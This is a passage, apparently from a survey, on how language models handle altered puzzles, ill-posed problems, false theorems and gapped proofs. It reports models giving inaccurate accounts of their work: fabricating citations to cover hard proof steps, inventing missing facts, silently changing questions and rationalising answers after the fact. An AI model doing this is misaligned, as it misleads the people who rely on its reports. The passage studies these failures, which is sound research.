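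One comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried the round-table problem with the speakers in a set order. The second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three speakers in order. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can speak first and third in two ways, which makes 20 suitable choices and a probability of 20/720, or 1/36.

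Claude first restated both conditions correctly. It then wrote that they mean all three people must sit consecutively, which is true but too weak, because it allows the second speaker to sit at one end of the three. It then followed the original problem's solution and gave the same answer, 1/12. Only two of the six speaking orders put the person in the middle second, so 1/12 is three times too large. Like o1 on the chameleon problem, Claude proved something true and wrongly treated it as sufficient.

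Claude solved this problem in half of 20 attempts. Only about three of the ten failures were of the kind just described, so most had some other cause, even though the problem was chosen to illustrate borrowing.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's to memorisation, against 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight cases out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the difference between the two models could be chance. If the 40% is accurate, memorisation would have a moderate effect on o1-mini's scores. It would account for about 22 of the 56 problems on which the model failed the hard version after solving an easier one. The model's total fell by 44, from 263 correct answers on the originals to 219 on the hard perturbations.

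Their category also covers more than borrowed methods. In another example, the original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the altered version changes the equation and asks for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found that n could be 10 or 13 but gave both values instead of just 10. Its method was sound, but it had carried over the original request for all solutions, which this reference counts as misreading the question.

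Errors can also be checked automatically by counting how often a wrong answer to the hard perturbation is the correct answer to the original. This was true of 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61. The count misses cases where the model applied the old method to the new numbers and got a new wrong answer. It can also include coincidences, but these seem to be rare for o1-mini, since none of its 14 errors on the simple perturbations matched the original answer.

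Huang and colleagues also tested the models with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the simple perturbations, this helped most models, as expected. On the hard perturbations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 38.7% to 49.5%, while o1-mini stayed at 78.5% because 24 answers became right and 24 became wrong. Huang and colleagues take the newly wrong answers as a sign that the original solution misled the model. But two runs of the same model would also disagree on some problems, and if the example had no effect, the changes would roughly cancel out, as they did here. With an unrelated example from the same branch of mathematics, o1-mini scored slightly lower, at 76.0%, so the original solution was at least no more harmful than an unrelated one.

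### Puzzles made trivial

Trivialised puzzles avoid the problem of difficulty. A well-known puzzle has 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one from open to closed or back, and so on. Ten are open at the end. The trivialised version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini still answered 10.

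Malek and colleagues wrote 97 such unpuzzles, including the chameleon question. Another describes a woman called Linda who majored in philosophy, cares about social justice and is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The second is certain, because the question states it. o1 answered as if this were the original Linda problem, in which the choice is between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist". Its answer cited the rule that adding a condition can never make something more likely, and chose the bank teller. The rule is correct but doesn't apply here, because neither option adds a condition to the other.

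All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the full puzzles. o3 scored 87.6% on the puzzles and 74.2% on the unpuzzles, o1 scored 86.7% and 59.8%, and GPT-4o scored 75.3% and 19.6%. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives a gap of 9.1 points for o3, where the table implies 13.4.)

Human readers also looked for material carried over from the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. Six of those 38 still reached the right answer. In 22 others, o1 essentially reproduced the old solution and got the answer wrong.

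The instructions for writing unpuzzles make the failure rates higher than they would be on trivial questions in general. Annotators had to check that large models still gave the old answer or used the old solution, and to try another edit if the models did not. They therefore discarded many of the edits that failed to mislead a model. This selection is reasonable for a collection of warning examples, but "GPT-4o fails 80% of trivialised puzzles" would be a misleading summary of the results.

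A model might fail an unpuzzle because it is bad at easy questions in general. To test for this, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the unpuzzles, keeping the logic but removing the famous setting. The chameleons, for instance, became supporters of three London football clubs. If a model can solve the reworded version but not the unpuzzle, the resemblance to the famous puzzle probably caused the failure. The table gives accuracy in per cent on these 64 items for eight of the nine models tested.

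| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better on the reworded items, by 5 to 19 points. For o3 the gain was three or four puzzles, and on this subset the model did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals.

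The control has a serious weakness. A strong model, either o1 or a version of Gemini Flash, wrote each rewording and then had to solve it, writing another if it failed. The rewordings are therefore ones that a model got right, while the unpuzzles are wordings that models tended to get wrong. If some wordings are clearer than others for reasons unrelated to famous puzzles, this procedure would tend to make the rewordings clearer than the unpuzzles. That would produce a gap in accuracy even if no model had memorized the famous puzzles.

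Selection probably doesn't account for the whole gap. GPT-4o was not used to choose the rewordings, yet it gained the most, 19 points, while o1 was used to help choose them and gained only 9. Human readers also found carried-over material, which is direct evidence that does not depend on the rewordings. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and a fairer control would keep every valid rewording whether or not a model could solve it.

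A more basic problem with the PHANTOM RECALL benchmark is that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe their changes in two incompatible ways. They started with 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants. In one place, they say the variants keep the reasoning of the original and change superficial details and the answer. In another, they say they aimed to make each question "as trivial as possible". If the reasoning is the same, the old method still works, so a wrong answer suggests that the model remembered the original answer or made a slip. But if the puzzle has become trivial, the old method no longer fits, and the model may well have gone wrong by applying it.

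At least one printed variant matches neither description. In it, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. In the usual riddle the river is frozen, but the variant takes place on a hot, rainy day. A later rewording asks whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely, so the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. That answer isn't trivial, and reaching it takes a new idea. The open question also allows other answers, such as a dog in a boat. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised the wording when a model found a valid answer they had not intended, and rewrote 43 of the open-ended variants to limit the possible answers.

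Leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles, but by human marking, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. People find the variants easier than the models do. Without knowing which variants the old method still solves, we cannot tell how much of this large drop comes from models reusing it.

### Whether reasoning models borrow more

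ReasoningTrap and Unpuzzles seem to conflict on whether extended thinking helps with altered puzzles. On ReasoningTrap's puzzles, most models did worse with extended thinking. On the unpuzzles, o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1 all did far better than GPT-4o, and Malek and colleagues call the performance of thinking models encouraging. In PHANTOM RECALL, o3 also did better than GPT-4o. It solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o could not, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 could not.

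Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. o3 and GPT-4o are different products, whereas ReasoningTrap's clearest results compare a single model with itself. The nearest equivalent in the other studies is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its thinking version, which appear in both MATH-Perturb and Unpuzzles, though not in exactly the same releases. On MATH-Perturb's hard perturbations, the thinking version scored 11 points higher. On the 64 unpuzzles it scored 17 points lower, even though the two versions did equally well on the famous puzzles. For this pair, thinking helped when the altered problem was hard but hurt when it was easy, so Unpuzzles agrees with ReasoningTrap.

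Even so, the thinking version may not have borrowed old solutions more than the ordinary version did. It also scored 22 points lower on the reworded unpuzzles, which have no famous wording to trigger an old solution. Removing the famous setting raised its score by 12 points, compared with 17 for the ordinary version. Something other than familiarity must have lowered its scores on easy questions, perhaps a tendency to look for complications in any puzzle. The same effect could have contributed to the lower scores in ReasoningTrap, although the contamination ratio there links at least some of the errors to the original solutions.

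The selection of puzzles may also have affected the ranking. An annotator who keeps only the edits that fool a particular model will produce a test on which that model does badly. The annotators' example names Gemini. If the annotators mostly consulted conventional models, reasoning models had an advantage.

How the two models compare also depends on whether borrowing is counted per problem or per error. On the 97 unpuzzles, o1 gave 39 wrong answers, 32 of which contained material from the original puzzle. GPT-4o gave 78 wrong answers, 63 of which contained such material. The rate per problem is 65% for GPT-4o and 33% for o1, but the rate per error is almost the same, at 81% for GPT-4o and 82% for o1.

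MATH-Perturb shows a similar pattern on its narrower measure. GPT-4o gave the original problem's answer to 14 of the 279 hard perturbations, which made up 8% of its errors. For o1-mini the count was only 9, but that was 15% of its errors. Huang and colleagues expected the larger share because stronger models make fewer ordinary mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, so solutions carried over from the original problems account for more of their remaining errors.

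These comparisons involve models from 2024 and early 2025. Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models on altered riddles, but with thinking turned off. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning settings, but none of their changes made the old method invalid. It is therefore still unclear whether extended thinking makes the frontier models of 2026 more or less likely to borrow a method. A good test would run each model with thinking on and off, using unpuzzles and rewordings chosen before the researchers saw any model's answers.

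## Problems that have no answer as stated

In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduce FaultyMath, a set of 363 problems that have no solution as written, with this example: Lily got three cookies from a friend yesterday and ate five for breakfast. Today the friend gave her three more. How many does she have now? Language models have often answered 1, from 3 − 5 + 3. They point out that Lily cannot eat five cookies if she has only three. She may have had some left over from earlier, but then the question doesn't give enough information. If she started with x cookies, she now has x + 1, and x must be at least 2 for her to have eaten five. She therefore has at least three now, so 1 is wrong on either reading.

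A problem is ill-posed if it contains a contradiction, lacks a necessary assumption or has no unique answer. Every method is wrong for such a problem, so any answer without a warning is a failure. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying that the problem is flawed or beyond the model. Ill-posed problems are therefore the clearest test of whether a model stops when it should. With altered problems, it was often unclear whether a model had used the old method or had tried a new one and failed. But ill-posed problems show less about where a model's method came from, and most of the tests treat a one-line wrong answer the same as a long one.

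To build FaultyMath, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 2,000 valid competition problems into faulty ones. GPT-4 then tried to solve each one, received an explanation of the supposed flaw, and judged whether the problem was faulty. The researchers kept the 635 problems that GPT-4 classified as faulty only after receiving the explanation. Human annotators found that 272 of these (43%) were solvable, so GPT-4 had accepted a mistaken explanation for each of them.

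Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the ten models on the remaining 363 problems, but noticed the flaw in only a third of them. Llama 3 70B noticed it in 7%. When the prompt hinted that the problem might be faulty, Gemini's score rose to 96% and every other model reached at least 58%. However, a model that always agreed with the hint would score 100%, so these scores don't measure how well the models can find a flaw.

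### Rejected submissions

Son, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) paid mathematicians and students to write new problems for the SOOHAK benchmark and rejected some submissions as ill-posed. They later chose 99 of the rejected problems for a separate test. The contributors had submitted these as ordinary problems, so the flaws were unintentional. A response is correct only if it diagnoses the flaw. It fails if it answers as though the problem were sound or declines without addressing the mathematics.

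The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for six of the eleven models. All of them had reasoning turned on.

| Model | Ill-posed problems (99) | Research-level problems (340) | Easier problems (702) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5 | 9.6 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8 | 11.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 26.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4 | 30.4 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 51.4 |
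| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 8.0 | 56.2 |

Models that solve more problems are not reliably better at rejecting ill-posed ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved three times as many research-level problems as GLM-5 but diagnosed fewer flaws. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did about equally well on the research-level problems, but their scores on the ill-posed ones differed by 47 points. Across all eleven models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

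With 99 items, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. GLM-5's 8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be luck, and the order of the five models that scored between 41% and 44% isn't meaningful. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 23-point gap between GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, or for Qwen3-235B's near-total failure. A model could also do well here by calling every hard problem flawed. GLM-5 solved 63% of the easier problems, so it evidently doesn't reject problems indiscriminately, but counting the valid research-level problems that each model called ill-posed would make the comparison fairer.

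More computation helped models solve problems but did not clearly help them reject ill-posed ones. With more reasoning effort and a longer limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the research-level problems at least once in three tries, up from 18.5%. Its score on the ill-posed problems, measured in the same way, fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only five items. Larger models were not consistently better at rejecting ill-posed problems. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model scored 11% on them, the 8-billion-parameter model 5%, the 32-billion-parameter model 28%, and Qwen3-235B 5%.

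### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models catch fewer flaws in questions than ordinary models do, even though they spend longer on each problem. The paper collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It illustrates the problem with a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, which leaves out the dog's weight. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

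For three of the mathematics and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before each problem's final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing context. They also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it abstained no more often on one set of word problems and less often on another. A similar experiment with o1 gave mixed results.

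The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a copy after each stage of training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see when abstention changed. It mostly improved during the first two stages, in which the model learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. It fell after the third stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and gave no credit for abstaining. But on questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of the declines.

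*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models detect flawed problems better than non-reasoning models do. The study paired 1,129 altered problems with their originals. In one altered problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with minus $200. On a 0-to-1 scale for recognising such flaws, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.82 and its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek V3, scored 0.59. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs scored 0.63, while the ordinary Llama model of that size scored 0.22.

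The two studies may disagree because they use different kinds of flaw. About two thirds of Ma and colleagues' problems contain a contradiction or a false assumption, and only about 12% lack information (counting each problem equally). A contradiction like Zaid's appears during the calculation, so a model that works through every step is likely to come across it. A missing number gives no such signal, and a model has many chances to invent the number during a long chain of thought. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

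In both studies, a short instruction helped. Ma and colleagues added a request to solve the problems "with criticism", and Qwen2.5-7B's score on the flawed problems rose from 44% to 67%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell by only about one point. Kirichenko and colleagues used a prompt that described when a model should not answer, and models abstained more often without refusing many more answerable questions. The models evidently had some ability to detect flaws but did not use it by default.

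### Noticing a flaw and carrying on

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small reasoning models with a prompt that told them to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-14B, abstained on only 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main test, and the worst abstained on 17%. Some failures were confident answers based on invented facts. In a problem about buying an appliance, for example, a model made up a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate the saving. In other cases, the model repeated its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, which wastes computation but doesn't give the reader a wrong answer to believe.

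Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models had noticed the flaws by interrupting their reasoning at several points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model abstained at least once, although some of these abstentions may be luck, since it had several chances on each problem. The models could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but the researchers had already told them that it was when asking for the explanation.

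Liu and colleagues found evidence that doesn't depend on such a request. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The activity therefore differs between the two kinds of problem, but this doesn't show that the models could use the difference. The classifier may have picked up a side effect of the flaw, such as more hesitant wording in the chain of thought.

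Sometimes a model writes down the flaw in a problem and keeps trying to solve it anyway. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that need little or no reasoning. One describes a recipe with 200 ml of milk, where the batter takes 60% and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally. Each should therefore get 40 ml, but the prompt says the frosting takes 70 ml. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs soon wrote that something was wrong, then spent more than 29,000 tokens trying to make sense of the numbers. When the prompt included instructions about such traps, the model answered correctly in 2,760 tokens.

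The benchmark's main scores count only answers a model finishes within 1,000 tokens, so a low score may partly reflect unfinished answers. On the flawed mathematics prompts, DeepSeek R1 scored zero without instructions and 76% with them, while GPT-4o went from 16% to 68%. With instructions and no token limit, R1 and o3-mini averaged higher than GPT-4o across all the prompts. People from the researchers' organisation answered 25 of the prompts without instructions and got 82% right. They also found the mathematics prompts hardest.

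In AbstentionBench, too, models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought than in their final answers. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it when they gave models impossible requests.

### False theorems

Petrov and colleagues criticise tests like these because ill-posed questions are inherently ambiguous or contradictory, as with Lily's possible leftovers. A false theorem avoids the ambiguity because it is definitely false, and the right response is to say so. BrokenMath contains 501 such statements, made from problems in 2025 competitions. GPT-5 gave supposed proofs of 28.5% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1% and DeepSeek V3.1 70.1%.

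The models did worse when they could not solve the original problem. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47% when it had not. This suggests that some of the failures are mathematical mistakes rather than deference to the user, since a model that cannot prove the true theorem is less likely to see why the altered one is false.

Petrov and colleagues also edited conversations so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, and then asked it for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as before, but the weaker models accepted false statements more often, by up to 15.6 points. Deference to the user is a less natural explanation here, because the claim no longer came from the user. Telling models to check the statement before proving it helped DeepSeek V3.1 most, reducing its rate of false proofs from 70%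 to about 36%.

### Orders to always answer

Instructions can also make models less likely to stop. Companies that build products on language models often tell them to answer every question. In 2026, a researcher tested eleven models by adding such an instruction to a harmless message about a quality audit. The instruction required the model to answer with a letter and forbade it to say that it lacked information. The tasks included unanswerable questions, ambiguous requests and proposed solutions that might contain mistakes.

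Accuracy across all tasks fell by 27 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 points for GPT-5.4. It fell by only 2 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which could be due to chance. When the researcher combined the order with a threat to the model's survival, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from recognising every unanswerable question to recognising only 16% of them, while its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. The threat had almost no effect without the order.

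A model that follows the instruction to pick a letter may have noticed the flaw, because the instruction rules out the correct response. The result therefore partly measures obedience, and a developer who needs a letter for every question might even prefer this behavior. But the person who reads the answer often didn't write the instruction, and can't tell from a letter alone that the question is flawed.

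### Open and silent repair

Someone who asks a defective question may still want an answer, as in the infertile rabbits example. A test that accepted only refusals would penalise a model for helpfully fixing the question and answering it.

In open repair, a model points out the flaw in a problem, states how it is changing the problem and solves the new version. Most of the tests described here leave room for this. Son and colleagues fail an answer that treats the problem as sound, and Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer with caveats as abstention. In silent repair, the model solves the new version as if it were the one in the question. Liu and colleagues' prompt explicitly forbade extra assumptions, so the handling charge that one model invented can't be defended as helpful.

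Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, came across silent repair while looking for ways to stop students from giving their homework to chatbots. A common textbook exercise asks students to prove or disprove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is always irrational, which is true. The researchers deleted the first "rational", so the statement covered any nonzero number and became false, because √2 × √2 = 2. ChatGPT and Gemini restored the missing word, declared the statement true and began proving the original.

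The usual proof supposes that r is a nonzero rational number, x is irrational and their product p is rational. Dividing by r gives x = p/r. A rational number divided by a nonzero rational number is rational, so x would be rational, a contradiction. The argument depends on the deleted word. If r and x are both √2, then p is 2 and p/r is √2 again, so there is no contradiction.

The altered exercise was well-posed. Its correct answer was "disprove", but the models gave the opposite answer. Their restatement included the word "rational", so an attentive reader could have spotted the change, but the published sample response does not mention it. Alexander and colleagues describe such responses as common but do not measure how often they occur.

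The model could have added one sentence explaining that the statement is false as written, with √2 × √2 as a counterexample, before proving the version with the missing word. That would help both a student who had left the word out by accident and one who meant the question as written. Either student could be asking, so adding the word without saying so could mislead the second. The risk is greater in research, where someone may later apply the result to a case that the added condition excludes.

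BrokenArXiv, a newer test, scores the two kinds of repair differently. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements that recent research papers have refuted. A model gets no points for claiming to have proved the statement, one for a silent repair, two for an open repair or for admitting that it has no complete proof, and three for saying that the statement is false. A repaired statement that still contradicts the paper earns at most one point. A model that always admitted to having no complete proof would get two of the three points each time, or 66.7%.

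The October 2026 results include much newer models than SOOHAK's. The table also gives their percentage accuracy on research problems with a definite final answer.

| Model | False claims | Problems with a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8 | 83.0 |

Gemini 4 Argon solved slightly more problems than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored far below it on the false claims, at 39.8%, or an average of 1.19 points out of 3. An average that low means at least 40% of its responses scored zero or one. In those responses, it claimed to have a proof, silently changed the claim, or offered a repair that the paper also refutes. Even among the strongest models of late 2026, skill at solving problems does not guarantee that a model will stop when it should.

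The best models have improved a great deal. GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses to BrokenArXiv's August set. It called the claim false in 77 responses and said it could not prove it in the other 91. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model a year earlier, claimed to prove more than a quarter of the false theorems in BrokenMath. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since BrokenArXiv asks models to try to prove a claim, while BrokenMath tells them to prove it.

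## Arguments that hide a missing step

When a sound problem is too hard for a model, the model could report partial progress or report that it has no proof. Some models instead write an argument that looks complete but has a gap, meaning that a claim the conclusion depends on is either unsupported or supported only by an invalid inference.

Every written proof skips some steps, so an omission is not automatically a gap. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026), mathematicians graded AI solutions to unpublished research problems. They could call a flaw minor only if they were so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. A gap that fails this test is often the step that makes the problem hard. Filling it then takes a new idea, so the method as written doesn't fit the problem, even if every other line is correct.

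### A right answer without a proof

A solution can reach the correct answer despite a gap in its argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for such gaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for American undergraduates. Six models attempted the 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. In separate runs, models split each correct solution into steps and picked out the ones that led to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution ever acknowledged this. The researchers read every flagged case and called the confirmed ones "unfaithful illogical shortcuts".

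One problem, from the December 2024 exam, asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, first gave a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2 for n = 1. The value of c is wrong, since the left side is 12 and c has to be 3, but this slip is easy to fix. For n = 2, the model tried a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the left side 14, and found that no integer c fits. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

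One failed attempt leaves infinitely many other possibilities for n = 2 alone, and a proof has to exclude them all. Suppose there is a solution for n = 2. Since 3b² is a multiple of 3, 2a² and 4c² leave the same remainder on division by 3. A square leaves 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2 and 4c² leaves 0 or 1. Both must leave 0, so a and c are multiples of 3. Then 2a² and 4c² are multiples of 9, so 3b² is too, and b is also a multiple of 3. Dividing all three numbers by 3 gives a smaller solution, and repeating this would produce an endless decreasing sequence of positive integers, which is impossible. For n of 3 or more, a similar argument shows that a, b and c must all be even. Claude's solution contains none of this reasoning, which is nearly the whole proof.

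A model can also fill the gap with an inference that looks like mathematics but doesn't prove the claim. On another Putnam problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on had to show that a certain determinant is not zero. It correctly recalled that determinants of this type are perfect squares and treated this as the key to the proof, but zero is a perfect square too. It also pointed out that a small corner of the matrix had a non-zero determinant, which doesn't prove that the determinant of the whole matrix is non-zero.

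The table gives the number of correct solutions that contained a confirmed shortcut.

| Models compared by Arcuschin and colleagues | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 13 of 69 (18.8%) | 5 of 114 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 2 of 172 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B and QwQ 32B | 10 of 41 (24.4%) | 1 of 115 (0.9%) |

The paper reports 8.7% and 2.4% for the Qwen models, but those figures seem to come from dividing each model's count by the other model's total. The reasoning model did better in each pair, although the DeepSeek difference could easily be chance.

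Looking only at correct answers misses many of the shortcuts. The researchers ran Claude, with thinking off, twice more on each of the 13 problems where it had already taken a shortcut. Of the 26 new solutions, 13 were correct, and five of those contained a shortcut, compared with 12 of the 13 wrong ones. The rates would be lower on problems not selected this way, but they suggest that Claude regularly skips steps on certain problems. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all the cases, since the researchers confirmed 14 on the December 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

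### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar in much easier questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It answered no, explaining that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. In a separate conversation, they asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. By the same argument, the answer is yes, but the model instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

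The full test had 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as contradictory if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's usual bias on that type of question. About 13% of pairs were contradictory for GPT-4o-mini, compared with only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers. When the question was reversed, it gave the same book about 600 pages every time. Its figure for *House of Leaves* stayed at about 700, so it usually answered yes to both questions. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation, since the model appears to settle on yes or no and then find reasons. They acknowledge that the different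 word order might instead lead the model to recall different facts. Finding out whether the "yes" came before the page count would take other kinds of test. In either case, the conclusion depends on a number that the model asserted without support.

More thinking sometimes replaced an admission of ignorance with a made-up reason. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to commit to yes or no at least once on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%. Contradictory pairs became slightly more common with the larger budget, though they were still very rare. In about 80% of those pairs, the model had answered "unknown" at least once with the smaller budget.

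### From olympiad proofs to open problems

Models first became very good at competitions that check only the final answer, such as the AIME. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) was the first study to grade their written proofs on a hard olympiad. It tested eleven leading reasoning models on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad and found substantial limitations in rigorous proof, which final-answer grading had hidden.

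Models have improved quickly since then. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after their training. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left any essential step unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem under this rule. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts.

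*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems and said it had fully solved 63% of them. Complete machine-checkable proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this repair rate normal for frontier mathematics. The best models therefore no longer typically leave hidden gaps in their solutions to olympiad problems, and the more informative cases now come from research.

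### What referees found in research proofs

A flawed research proof can convince the developers of the model that wrote it. The First Proof project tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first round of ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI reported that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. OpenAI had also thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

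Grading was much more formal in the June round. Four systems produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. The editors passed 17 submissions, failed 19 and judged that three needed major revisions. Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine matters in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps.

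ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems and failed on five. In all five failures, it gave a citation in place of the hardest step. For Problem 4, which concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, it stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such result. The remaining steps were correct, but the proof was circular because they relied on the quoted theorem.

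The error in problem 5 was subtler. The task was to decide whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT's argument depended on a property holding from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees this only for almost every one. A second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on the exceptions. ChatGPT had called this property the "key point", and one referee reported that the cited result was weaker than claimed. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-specialist would find the error hard to isolate.

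In the solution to problem 3, the sources cited for two key lemmas contained neither, and a slightly weaker form of one lemma would already imply a version of an open conjecture. The solution to problem 8 was clear until the crucial step, where it appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important but irrelevant works. The solution to problem 10 cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how to apply it, and the referees thought the solution needed much more argument.

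The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. It called for complete proofs or careful citations for every intermediate statement, and included an instruction not to return until the model had a complete proof. A citation at least appeared to satisfy that instruction, which an honest partial solution would have violated. But the model produced the five successful solutions with the same prompt, and separating the prompt's effect from the model's own tendencies would require a run with a different prompt.

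Some of the other systems' failures did not involve a hidden gap. Momus, a system built at Princeton on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer in two submissions and used an invented definition unrelated to the problem in a third.

### Admitting the gap

Some unsuccessful submissions did identify what was missing. On problem 4, ProofCouncil, a system built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, made progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. On problem 5, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, listed conditions that would be enough for a proof and said it had not proved any of them.

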